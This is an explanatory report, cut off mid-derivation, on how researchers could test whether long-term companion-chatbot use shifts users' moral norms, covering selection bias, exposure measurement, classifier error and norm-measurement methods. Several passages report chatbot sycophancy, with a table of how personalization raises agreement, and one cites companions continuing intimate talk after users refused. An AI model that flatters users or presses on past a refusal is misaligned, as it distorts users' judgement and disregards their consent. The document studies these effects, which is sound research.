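# What Evidence Could Show That Long-Term Chatbot Use Shifts Users' Moral Norms

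## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for an ongoing personal relationship, as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies build products for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.ai, but people also use general assistants like ChatGPT this way. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts any system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. Survey evidence supports this broad definition. In May 2026, Elon University surveyed Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes and found that 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, while only 8% had used Character.ai (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026).

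Critics worry that months of talking to a companion built to please can make harmful attitudes seem normal. This is usually called normalization, a lasting change in which conduct a person once judged wrong comes to seem acceptable or common. Some users share this worry. In *Digital Companionship* (2025), a 40-year-old woman who uses Replika suggested that rights for AI could be a way of "protecting humans from moral degeneration by abusing AI".

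In a hypothetical case, a 25-year-old man talks to the same companion chatbot most evenings for a year. He complains about women he has dated, then about women at work, and eventually about women in general. The chatbot sympathises but never argues for his view or objects to it. By the end of the year he speaks of women with open contempt, and his sister blames the app. She may be right, but her complaint could mean several things, and each needs its own evidence.

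### What "it normalizes harmful attitudes" could mean

She might mean his personal moral attitude, which is what he thinks is right or wrong. Perhaps he once thought it wrong to belittle a colleague for being a woman and no longer does. Or she might mean a perceived norm, which is a belief about what other people do (a descriptive norm) or approve of (an injunctive norm). His own opinion of women could stay the same while he comes to believe that most men share it. Or she might mean his conduct, which is how he treats her and the women he works with.

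Attitudes, perceived norms and conduct can change separately. A researcher on disparaging humour, writing in Medical Xpress (2016), describes what he and his colleagues call prejudiced norm theory. According to the theory, prejudiced people mostly hide their views because they fear criticism. A disparaging joke changes their sense of what the people around them will accept, and they become less guarded. Their conduct changes with the perceived norm, while their underlying attitude stays the same. A questionnaire about the man's attitudes alone would then find no change, even though his sister would have good reason to complain about his conduct.

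A companion chatbot could shift a few users a long way and leave most unchanged. In the humour studies, the men who reported greater tolerance of gender harassment were those higher in hostile sexism (antagonism towards women). On a 100-point scale, a mean rise of 2 points could come from every user moving 2 points, or from one user in ten moving 20 while the rest stay still. A study that reports only the mean would miss the second pattern, which is arguably more worrying.

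Finally, the attitude might be common among users without the chatbot having caused it. Much of what people know about chatbot use is correlational. NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), for instance, reports a link between how children use chatbots and their mental health, but children who were already struggling may use chatbots differently. The sister's evidence is weaker still, since it concerns one man.

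### Four routes by which users could change

If the companion did affect users' norms, it could have done so in at least four ways, which lead to different expectations about whose norms would shift and in which direction.

The most familiar route is argument. A chatbot can give reasons for a view, and the user may find them persuasive. If so, users should move towards whatever position the chatbot defends, wherever they started, and mainly on the subjects it argues about. Argument can make norms stricter as easily as looser, so a companion that argued against contempt should reduce it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to expect persuasion to vary in strength. Some users treat AI as an authority on matters of fact. Others see a chatbot as a corporate representative, quite unlike themselves,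 and so have little reason to copy its political attitudes. In the invented case the companion never argued, so this route cannot explain the change.

A companion can affirm a view the user supplies without arguing for it, either by approving of it or by letting it pass. The underlying tendency of chatbots to affirm users more than the case deserves is called sycophancy. Users do notice it; in the Elon survey, 35% said their bot at times agrees with them too much.

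Leibo and colleagues illustrate the danger with a story the journalist Max Fisher told in 2022. The alleged perpetrator of a violent incident had spent months swapping racist memes with a friend, each trying to shock the other. It "began as a joke", but in Fisher's account, after some six months the man sincerely felt what the memes expressed. Leibo and colleagues point out that the friend need not have been human. A user might send a companion chatbot an extremist joke just to see how it reacts. If the companion does not object, the user may learn that such jokes are tolerable. If it replies with a similar joke, the user may conclude that people in his community talk this way. Leibo and colleagues add that companies have a commercial reason to build companions that mirror the customer.

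The story is plausible, but there are two reasons to be careful with it. One is that it is a single case, pieced together afterwards, and it has another possible explanation. Topinka, who studied a Reddit community that traded in offensive visual jokes, describes the jokes as a "cloak" for racism. Perhaps the man in Fisher's story already held the views, and the jokes let him voice them until he no longer needed the cover. From outside, six months of gradually revealing those views would look much like six months of adopting them.

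The other difficulty comes from the same paper, in which Leibo and colleagues observe that a biased social media feed looks to the user like evidence of what friends believe, whereas a conversation with a chatbot carries no information about friends. If so, it is unclear why a mirrored joke would change a user's idea of what the community accepts. The effect may depend largely on whether the user sees the companion as a member of that community. In the Elon survey, 31% of companion users considered their chatbot a friend and 53% did not. The affirmation route therefore supports a firmer prediction about personal attitudes than about perceived norms.

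That prediction is divergence, meaning that affirmed users should move further in the direction they already leaned. For example, a man who resents women would grow more resentful, and a committed egalitarian would grow stricter about sexism. The spread of users' norms could therefore widen without the average changing.

The rehearsal route depends much more on what the user does than on the companion's opinions. Someone who spends a year giving orders to a machine, or insulting it, may carry the habit over to people. Gu, Chen and colleagues, in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, call this norm leakage (other authors call it spillover) and offer two reasons to expect it. People like to behave consistently across settings, and they infer their own attitudes partly from watching what they do. Carry-over should also be more likely when the two settings feel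 alike, so a companion that seems human should have a larger effect than a search box.

If rehearsal shifts users' norms, their manner and expectations should change before their opinions do, and the changes should follow how they themselves behave in the chats. A man who demeans his companion chatbot is rehearsing contempt towards it, whereas a man who politely confides in it about how much he dislikes women is not. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from short experiments, that human conversation still differs from talk with a machine in ways that may weaken the effect, and that some users may be practising patience. Users may also rehearse the role of the person being mistreated. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyses conversations in which a companion continued intimate talk after the user had explicitly refused it, and raises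 the concern that teenagers form their expectations of intimacy in such exchanges.

Lastly, the companion may matter because of whom it replaces. If the man used to spend his evenings with friends or a sister who told him when he was being unfair, and now spends them with an app, he has lost a source of correction even if the app itself doesn't influence him. The Elon figures show how different talking to AI is from talking to people. Only 17% of companion users said they often or sometimes feel judged after talking to AI, and 39% have told it things they would not tell other people.

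On this route, the effect comes from the human company that the user gives up. The content of the chats hardly matters, and any solitary hobby that took up the same evenings should have the same effect. If his friends were encouraging the contempt, seeing less of them should help. Participants in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people and chatbots, described both sides. One feared that a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear would lead to "never questioning your own behavior and patterns". Another, who is non-binary and transgender, would turn to a chatbot for affirmation because looking for it within the LGBTQ community could be disheartening and even transphobic. For someone in that position, correction from other people may itself be harmful.

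### The counterfactual, with a worked example

To say that the companion caused the man's contempt is to compare the year he had with the year he would have had without the companion. Researchers call the second year the counterfactual, and nobody can observe it. His own views from twelve months earlier are a poor substitute, since people of 25 change their minds for many reasons. Comparing his views before and after can therefore overstate the companion's effect or understate it. If men like him grew less hostile to women over the same year and his views didn't change, the companion may have kept him from becoming less hostile too.

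"Otherwise" also needs defining. Knox and colleagues measure harm against two alternatives, a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. The two can give different answers, since without a companion the man might have spent his evenings on a misogynist forum and ended up worse, but his companion may still have done damage compared with one that occasionally said "that seems unfair to her". Knox and colleagues also say that the causal links they propose are hypotheses for others to test.

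No one can observe the counterfactual for one person, so researchers estimate it for groups. Selection can bias these estimates. It occurs when people who already differ in attitude choose different chatbots or use them different amounts. An example with invented numbers shows how large the bias can be.

Suppose researchers score 2,000 adults from 0 to 100 on tolerance of contempt for women. Half of them lean hostile and average 50. The other half average 40. A companion chatbot is then released, and the hostile half like it better, so 700 of them start using it, compared with 300 of the others. The users' average is then 47 and the non-users' is 43, before the chatbot has influenced anyone.

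To compare such gaps across studies that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between the two means by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. The result is Cohen's d. If the standard deviation is 20, a gap of 4 points gives d = 4/20 = 0.2. Other studies report a correlation, r, which measures the strength of a linear association on a scale from −1 to 1. For two groups of equal size, r = d/√(d² + 4), so r is about half of d when effects are small.

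| Who gets the companion | True effect of the companion | Users' mean | Non-users' mean | d | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People choose for themselves | none | 47 | 43 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| People choose for themselves | +2 points | 49 | 43 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Chance decides | +2 points | 47 | 45 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

When people choose for themselves whether to use the companion, the comparison between users and non-users shows d = 0.2 even if the companion has no effect, and a true effect of 2 points looks like 6. Random assignment removes this distortion. If a coin toss decides who gets the companion, the two groups contain similar mixes of hostile and less hostile people, so both start at about 45, and the non-users show what the users would have been like without it. Random assignment also roughly balances every other difference between people, including those nobody thought to measure.

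A coin toss doesn't divide people perfectly, so chance can still produce a gap between the groups. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone will produce a gap of more than about 1.75 points only one time in twenty, so a study of that size has a fair chance of detecting a 2-point effect. With 100 in each group, that threshold rises to about 5.5 points, and a 2-point effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. An effect of this size (d = 0.1) would also be too small for a sister to notice. If scores follow the usual bell curve, a randomly chosen user would be more tolerant of contempt than a randomly chosen non-user about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

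### How many people use AI companions

Estimates of companion use vary widely, mostly because surveys ask different questions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026, in which 49% used chatbots, 10% used them for emotional support or advice, and 4% used them for companionship. Three months later, the Elon researchers put companion users at 27% of online American adults, but they counted anyone who had used AI in the past six months for any of seven purposes, including amusement. Only 20% of that group, or about 5% of online adults, had turned to AI for company when lonely, which is close to Pew's figure for companionship. About 9% of the group, or between 2% and 3% of online adults, had used it for romantic chat.

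British figures show the same spread. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,000 UK adults in which 31% of regular users of language models turned to the models for personal and emotional support, while only a small minority used companion apps. Among people aged 18 to 24, however, *Me, myself and AI* (Muldoon and Mullally, 2025) found that four in five had tried an AI companion and that roughly half of those were regular users. It also counts 68 million monthly users of English-language companion apps worldwide.

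Some children start using chatbots before their teens. Almost half of Americans aged 9 to 12 have used one, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), which draws on a survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. As with adults, fewer young people use chatbots for comfort than use them at all. In a Pew survey, 12% of US teenagers used them for emotional support or advice, according to Silberling's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (2026). In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 young people around the world, 33% said they had an AI companion, according to Slashdot's *New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). But 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong friendship in person, so few of them can have replaced all their close friends with an AI companion.

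All these figures will date quickly. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. The figures may also be too low, because people do not always describe their own use accurately. An earlier paper, also called *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), examined chat sessions that users had donated and found companionship more often than the users' stated motives suggested. Romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68.0% of the sessions, and role-play of illicit or taboo scenarios in 30.7%. People who donate their chats may be unusual, however.

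The surveys also show that selection is a practical problem. Rainie and Husser (2026), who directed the Elon survey, found companion use among 36% of online adults under 30 and 14% of those aged 65 or over, and among 30% of men and 24% of women. Two thirds of daily chatbot users were companion users, compared with 30% of people who use chatbots a few times a year. Companion users are therefore a younger and more male group than non-users, and the two groups' attitudes to women could easily have differed before anyone used a companion app.

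### The nearest precedent

Research on television, video games and pornography is the closest thing to a precedent. For decades, researchers have asked whether repeated exposure to violence or degrading sex makes such conduct seem more acceptable, which is nearly the same question as the one about companion chatbots. They met the same obstacles. Audiences choose what they watch and play, a laboratory session lasts an hour while the habit lasts years, and people's questionnaire answers may not match what they do. Even large numbers of studies did not settle the question. Researchers who pooled much the same literature on violent games still disagreed about what it showed. Research on social media gives a more recent reason for caution. Leibo and colleagues note that people who see mostly like-minded sources tend to be more polarised, yet several experiments that showed users opposing views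 found no effect on polarisation, and some found that it rose.

A chatbot differs from all of these in that it replies, remembers and adapts, and the user writes half the content. Most early chatbots relied on scripts or a narrow set of responses, but today's language models can converse fluently and carry details from one conversation to the next. Everyone who watches a film sees the same thing, including the researcher, whereas two people who use the same companion chatbot for a year have different conversations, each reflecting the views its user brought to it. For example, a man who resents women might get a year of sympathy for his complaints about them, while his neighbour uses the same app and gets sympathy about her job. Selection therefore continues inside the chat after users have chosen a product, and researchers can learn little about what either person was exposed to by counting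 hours of use.

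## Measuring what users are exposed to

Studies of media use have mostly measured how long or how often people use something. With a companion chatbot, measuring only time can miss an effect entirely. Suppose 1,000 men who resent women each spend 200 hours a year with the same companion. It sympathizes with half of them when they express contempt for women, and their tolerance of that contempt rises by 4 points on the 100-point scale. It objects when the other half express contempt, and their tolerance falls by 4 points. The average stays the same even though every man has changed, and no analysis of hours could distinguish the two halves because they all spent the same amount of time.

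Researchers should choose what to measure based on how they think chatbot use shifts moral norms. To test whether the chatbot's arguments shift them, researchers need to know which positions it defended. To test whether its affirmation does, they need to know how often the user voiced contempt and how the chatbot replied. To test the effect of rehearsal, they mostly need the user's own messages. Time spent with the chatbot is close to the right measure only if the harm comes from losing human company, and researchers would then also need to know whose company the user lost.

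### Asking users

The easiest method is to ask users, which intrudes little on their privacy because they reveal only what they choose to, but their answers are often wrong. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies that had both asked people about their media use and logged it. Across 66 comparisons covering about 52,000 people, self-reported and logged use had a correlation of only 0.38. The average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in only 3 of 49 comparisons, and the rest were split evenly between overestimates and underestimates. Scales of "problematic" use had a correlation of only 0.25 with logged use.

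Nearly all of those comparisons looked at phones or social media, and none looked at chatbots. The likely reasons for the error still apply to chatbot use, since people struggle to recall things they do often, in short bursts and alongside something else.

Questions about content can be too coarse. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) asked Character.AI users how much they used it for companionship, entertainment, productivity and curiosity. It also asked them to describe the relationship in a few keywords, which a language model sorted into the same four categories. These answers can distinguish someone seeking companionship from someone doing homework, but a user could give the same companionship rating whether the chatbot soothed or challenged them.

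Users may also misjudge what they talk about with chatbots. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared what 52 people said about their chatbot use with the 140,000 prompts in their histories. The participants under-reported how much they asked for judgments and decisions on personal questions, the kind of use that matters most for a study of moral norms.

### What measurement error does to a result

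Random error in a measure pulls correlations towards zero. Researchers call this attenuation, and the standard formula for it is:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of exposure × reliability of outcome)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects real differences between people. If logs were perfect, the reliability of self-report would be the square of its correlation with the logs, or 0.38² = 0.144. If exposure truly correlates at 0.10 with tolerance of contempt, and the attitude questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, a study using self-reported exposure would on average observe a correlation of 0.10 × √(0.144 × 0.8), or about 0.034.

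The table applies the same formula to other measures. The last column shows how many people a study would need for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation at the usual 5% significance level. The 0.144 comes from the pooled studies, while the reliabilities of the classifier and logged hours are assumptions.

| Exposure measure | Reliability | Observed r | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect record of the relevant content | 1.00 | 0.089 | 980 |
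| Good automatic classifier of content | 0.70 | 0.075 | 1,400 |
| Self-report | 0.144 | 0.034 | 6,800 |
| Exact log of hours, if hours correlate at 0.3 with the relevant content | 0.09 | 0.027 | 10,900 |

On these assumptions, an exact log of hours does worse than self-report, because it measures the wrong thing precisely.

Dividing a small observed correlation by 0.34 to estimate the true one is safe only if the errors in reported use are random, and they may not be. Parry and colleagues note that in several studies the accuracy of people's reports depended on how much they used the medium, and in one it depended on their well-being. If men who feel bad about their companion understate their use, the error can create or hide a link between use and attitudes. Dividing by 0.34 would also roughly triple any gap that came from selection.

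### Device and server logs

*Time Spent Playing Two Online Shooters Has No Measurable Effect* (Johannes, Vuorre and colleagues, 2022) used recorded playing time to study whether violent games affect anger in 2,580 players of Apex Legends and Outriders. The publishers supplied the start and end times of each session over six weeks, and the players reported three times how often they had felt angry. When someone played an hour a day more than usual, their anger over the next two weeks fell by 0.01 to 0.02 points on a 7-point scale, which is effectively zero. The estimate was less precise for Apex Legends, where the data could not rule out a half-point rise in anger from 1.6 extra hours a day.

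Better measurement should make a real effect easier to detect, so a null result from recorded play is more informative than one from recalled play. But this result doesn't establish that faulty recall produced the earlier positive findings, because the study also differed from many of them in design and outcome. Its sample was also unusual, since only 0.18% of invited Apex Legends players and 2.78% of invited Outriders players agreed to take part, and fewer than a quarter of the first-wave sample remained at the third survey. The outcome was a single question about anger, which is not a moral attitude.

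Hours of use also measure exposure better for a shooter game than for a companion chatbot, since an hour of Apex Legends nearly always involves armed combat. A phone can log how long a companion app was open, but not what anyone said in it. Parry and colleagues add that logs can count background activity as use and have gaps in coverage, and that people may behave differently when they know someone is tracking them. They also raise privacy concerns, though session times reveal far less than conversations do.

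Companies store users' conversations on their servers and rarely give outsiders access. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, attribute the small number of studies on companion users to this lack of access. They had 110 such users talk once a week for four weeks to a generic chatbot run by the researchers. From the third week, participants' perceptions of it began to converge on their perceptions of their own companions. Running the chatbot themselves gives researchers a full record without exposing anyone's past chats. It also lets them control the dose, for example with steering vectors, which adjust a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. However, four weekly sessions involve far less exposure than a year of nightly use.

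### Donated conversations

Users can also donate their conversations to researchers. European data-protection law gives people a right to the data a company holds on them, and participants in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) used this right to obtain and share their ChatGPT histories. To qualify, they needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which ensured long records but excluded light users.

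Users who donate their chats may also differ from those who don't. Of the 1,131 Character.AI users in the 2025 paper *The Rise of AI Companions*, only 237, or about one in five, donated chats, even though donors received a $20 bonus. The researchers adjusted for this with a Heckman model, which estimates who is likely to donate and corrects the results accordingly. The correction depends on assumptions about why people decline, and someone with a year of contemptuous chats has an obvious reason to keep them private.

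Conversation logs reveal much more private information than session times do. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, examined 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of them. They then removed messages in which users described themselves and asked a language model to guess users' country and gender from the rest. It scored 0.86 on country and 0.76 on gender, where 1 is perfect, though it mistook half of the women for men. Conversations also contain private information about other people. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) reports removing names on the donor's own device before upload, but acknowledges that donors describe workplaces and other people in ways no automatic method reliably removes. In the invented case, the man's sister and the women at his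 work would appear in the data without having agreed to it.

*From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between donors and their histories, which protects the donors but also means nobody can delete a history on request. A study of changing norms cannot use this safeguard, because it has to match each person's chats to the same person's later answers.

Showing participants their results can also change what researchers are trying to measure. When Cheng and colleagues showed donors a report on their own use, many were surprised and unhappy with it, and resolved to rely less on the chatbot for judgments. In a year-long study, researchers would do better to wait until the end to share such a report.

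### Classifying conversations automatically

Researchers use language models to label conversations when there are too many for people to read. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, labelled users' conversations automatically and linked the labels to those users' survey answers, without storing the text for the study. A study of moral norms could use the same method, with repeated questions about norms instead of well-being.

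A study from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, comes closer to moral questions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for what they call disempowerment. A smaller model first screened out irrelevant conversations, leaving about 110,000. A larger one then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on three kinds of risk:

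- Reality distortion potential: the chatbot could lead the user to false beliefs, for instance by confirming a delusion.
- Value judgment distortion potential: the user hands moral judgments to the chatbot.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on personal values, such as what to write to a partner.

Severe reality distortion potential was rare, occurring in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two were rarer at that level, though each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Moderate and severe cases together were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

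Value judgment distortion is the category closest to moral norms. In these conversations, users asked questions like "am I wrong", and the chatbot called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users rarely pushed back. But the label records who made the judgment and not which way it went, so a chatbot could get the same rating for talking a deferential user out of his contempt as for talking him into it. The man in the invented case never asks for a verdict, so he might not appear in this category. The screening step also dropped conversations where users showed malicious intent, which may have removed some of the most hostile ones.

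The classifier makes mistakes too. In a test on 50 conversations, its ratings matched a human's exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is respectable, but even a small error rate matters when severe cases are rare: the 0.076% rate amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the classifier wrongly rated just one in 200 of the 110,000 screened conversations as severe, about 550 of those 1,140 would be false alarms. A test on 50 conversations is too small to rule that out.

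Rates per conversation are also hard to translate into exposure per person. Someone who has 500 conversations a year would have roughly a one-in-three chance of encountering at least one severe case of reality distortion potential if the cases were distributed randomly, but they could just as easily be concentrated among a few users. The figures for severe cases also wouldn't capture a year of mild agreement, which is closer to what critics of companion chatbots fear.

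Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential harm had occurred. They found users acting on distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and users regretting actions the chatbot had guided in 0.018%. They found no cases of actual value judgment distortion, but caution that this does not show there were none. They saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not compare a user's views before and after, and they could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognised it in the same chat. Normalization would be especially hard to detect this way, because someone who no longer thinks contempt is wrong would not regret it.

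### When the user's attitude shapes the replies

A chatbot's replies depend partly on what the user has already told it, so the moral attitudes under study partly determine what the user is exposed to.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They had 38 US students use a chatbot as they normally would for two weeks, and collected about 90 queries from each. They then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the original poster to be in the wrong. Each dilemma ended with some version of "Was I wrong?", and the researchers counted how often a model failed to suggest any fault. They compared replies given with no background to those given with a student's conversations or a short memory profile distilled from them.

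| Model | No fault suggested, without context | Change with conversations (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |

In Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, an MIT News article on the study, Jain warns that models' behaviour can change as people interact with them over time. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because it compared replies with and without two weeks of context and did not track agreement from day to day. Some of the increase in agreement also had nothing to do with the user, since unrelated synthetic conversations made three of the models more agreeable.

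The political test is more relevant to attitudes. Students rated how closely explanations of ten policy topics matched their own views. Context alone made no significant difference, but when the model had correctly inferred a student's politics, the match improved by a quarter to half a point on a 4-point scale.

If men who received more sympathy for their contempt are later more contemptuous, the replies may have changed them, or their views may already have been hardening and drawn those replies. Adjusting for their initial attitudes helps only partly, because attitudes and replies can influence each other every week. Replies may also change what users ask. In data from 1,015 people in a longer study, Cheng and colleagues found that those who talked to sycophantic or biased chatbots asked more often for judgments and decisions.

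Researchers can partly separate the user's influence from the chatbot's by scoring the user's messages and the chatbot's replies separately. They can also send the same messages to several models, much as Jain and colleagues did with their dilemmas. If two models answer the same complaint differently, the difference comes from the models rather than the user.

### Models change during the study

The chatbot may change during a study. Sharma and colleagues found eight versions of Claude in use in a single week. Based on the table above, a user whose app moved from GPT 4.1 Mini to GPT 5.1 would get much less automatic agreement without having changed anything. A study that recorded only "ChatGPT, 12 months" would average over both models.

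Trends over time are hard to interpret. In conversations that Claude users had chosen to rate, moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models. Sharma and colleagues could not say whether the models were responsible, because the rise was too gradual for the release alone to explain and the people giving feedback may have changed.

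A long study therefore needs to record the exact model version behind each conversation, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything), and the memory settings, including what the memory contained at the time. The memory information may be the hardest to get. Jain and colleagues had to build their own memory profiles because companies do not expose their memory features to outside researchers. In their tests, the profile raised agreement more than the conversations did for three of the five models.

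## Measuring moral norms

The calculations above assumed an attitude questionnaire with a reliability of 0.8. But reliability only concerns random error, and people can answer consistently without revealing what they think. If the man in the invented case always tells researchers that belittling women is wrong, because he knows they want to hear it, his scores will be perfectly reliable and will miss any change in his views. Personal attitudes, perceived norms and conduct also need different instruments, each with its own weakness.

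### Questions about right and wrong

The simplest method is to describe an act in a sentence or two and ask how wrong it is. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used this method with participants in Hong Kong, who rated on 9-point scales how immoral each act was and how severely the person deserved punishment. In one scenario, a manager promoted his relative despite her poor performance. For the invented case, a scenario might describe a man who talks over the women in every meeting.

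Scenarios let researchers ask about the conduct that came up in the chats. But respondents are judging a stranger, with nothing at stake, and they fill in missing details themselves. Results also depend on the wording of the question. The Hong Kong chatbot shifted ratings of immorality, but its effect on punishment was weaker and inconsistent. And if most people already rate an act 9 out of 9, the scale cannot show them becoming stricter.

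Attitude scales use general statements instead. On a scale of hostile sexism, respondents might rate how far they agree that women exaggerate their problems at work. Most respondents can tell what such an item is about, so they can easily give the respectable answer.

An established scale may measure something other than a moral view. The Buss–Perry Aggression Questionnaire, for example, is a standard measure of aggressiveness. *Stereotypically Yours* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used it to test chatbots playing characters of different races. One item reads "If I have to resort to violence to protect my rights, I will", which is a prediction about the respondent's own behaviour. Other items concern bitterness or suspicion. Someone could score high and still think violence is wrong, so a higher score after a year with a companion chatbot would not show that the user had come to find violence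 acceptable.

### Questions about what others approve of

To measure perceived norms, researchers can ask, "Of 100 men your age, how many would object if a friend belittled a woman at work?" (an injunctive norm) or "How many have done it in the past month?" (a descriptive one). Respondents have little reason to think hard about either question and may assume that other people share their opinion.

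Krupka and Weber (2008), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, dealt with this by paying people for correctly guessing how others would rate an action. Their 115 participants read about a situation and rated each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". In the practice example, someone found a wallet in a coffee shop and could take it, leave it, hand it to the manager or ask around for its owner. The researchers then picked one action at random from the other situations and paid $5 to everyone whose rating matched the most common one in the session. Participants who saw nothing wrong with an action but expected others to condemn it therefore had a reason to rate it as inappropriate. The scale had no neutral option, because people trying to match each other might all have chosen it.

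Krupka and Weber then checked whether the ratings predicted behaviour. They assumed that people weigh money against appropriateness:

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

Here u(a) is how attractive action a is to the person, π(a) is the money it earns them, V is the value they place on that money, N(a) is how appropriate others consider the action, and γ is how much the person cares about that. If two situations have the same payoffs but different appropriateness ratings, anyone whose γ is large enough should behave differently in them.

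Their test used two versions of the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide $10 with a stranger. In the standard version, the player starts with all $10 and can give some away. In the "bully" version, both start with $5, and the player can give money or take it. When the player kept $8 and left $2, 52% of raters called it "somewhat" inappropriate in the standard version, while 57% called it "very" inappropriate in the bully version, where it meant taking $3. Other students then played for real money. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 18% split the money equally in the standard version and 37% in the bully version, consistent with the ratings. The groups were small, with 33 and 49 players.

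A chatbot study would have to decide whom participants are trying to match. Krupka and Weber point out that groups can have different norms. If companion users earn money for matching each other, a shift in their ratings could mean that their view of society has changed or only that their view of their fellow users has. A better design would pay them for matching a fixed outside group, such as men of the same age who don't use companions and who gave their ratings beforehand. Researchers could then also see whether users were wrong about that group. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games: Spectators vs. Stakeholders*, found stable ratings whether the raters were dictators, recipients or uninvolved, which suggests that people can set their own interests aside in this task. For the same reason, the task cannot replace a measure of personal attitudes.

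### Choices and conduct

Economic games measure norms through choices that cost players money rather than through stated opinions. Besides the dictator game, researchers use the third-party punishment game, in which a player sees someone treat another player unfairly and can give up some money to have the unfair player fined. Paying to punish is good evidence that the player cares about a norm, because the player gains nothing from it.

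The weakness of these games is that they only involve dividing money between strangers. A man could share generously and still despise the women he works with. Researchers could tell him that the other player is a woman, but he might then guess what they are studying. Small changes in the set-up also affect what people do, as in the bully version.

The man's sister is complaining about how he behaves outside the study. Researchers could ask a colleague how often he mocked or interrupted a woman in the past month. But colleagues would have to agree to take part, and someone who already blames the app, as his sister does, is not a neutral witness. Workplace complaints are less open to this bias, but they are rare. If 1 man in 100 drew a complaint each year, researchers would need about 2,300 men in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

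### Social desirability and the list experiment

Social desirability bias is people's tendency to give answers that make them look good. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) cites early election surveys that overstated turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points, and a review in which 30–70% of clinically confirmed drug users under-reported their use. According to the paper, the bias arises only if respondents have someone in mind, possibly themselves, who might learn their answer, think they know which answer that person prefers, and expect to suffer in some way for giving a different one. An anonymous online survey therefore removes some of the pressure, but not the pressure a man feels when he doesn't want to see himself as sexist.

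If chatbot users and non-users understate their contempt by the same amount, the measured gap between them is still correct. But the companion may also change how candid users are. After a year in which nobody objected to his remarks, the man may be less guarded in a survey, as prejudiced norm theory would predict. Researchers would then record a rise in contempt even though only his frankness had increased.

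A list experiment is meant to encourage honest answers on sensitive topics by hiding each person's answer. One group sees four harmless statements and reports only how many are true of them. Another group sees the same four plus a sensitive one. If people are randomly assigned to the groups, the difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true.

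Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey taken after Kenya's 2007 election. The four harmless items included seeing campaign posters nearby and discussing the campaign with a traditional leader. One group's list also included receiving money from a party or politician, and another's also included voting for someone because of such money. The table shows how many people reported each count.

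| List | One true | Two true | Three true | Four true | Five true | Average count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four items only | 290 | 235 | 72 | 25 | – | 1.73 |
| Plus "received money" | 235 | 280 | 96 | 30 | 12 | 1.93 |
| Plus "voted because of money" | 215 | 204 | 113 | 29 | 8 | 1.96 |

The averages imply that 20% of people received money (1.93 − 1.73 = 0.20) and that 23% voted a certain way because of it. The second group can't be larger than the first, since nobody can be swayed by money they never received. The discrepancy is probably due to chance, because each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

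The margin is so wide for two reasons. Only some of the respondents see the sensitive item, and everyone's answer to it is buried in their answers to the others. For N people split evenly between two lists, the variance of the estimate is:

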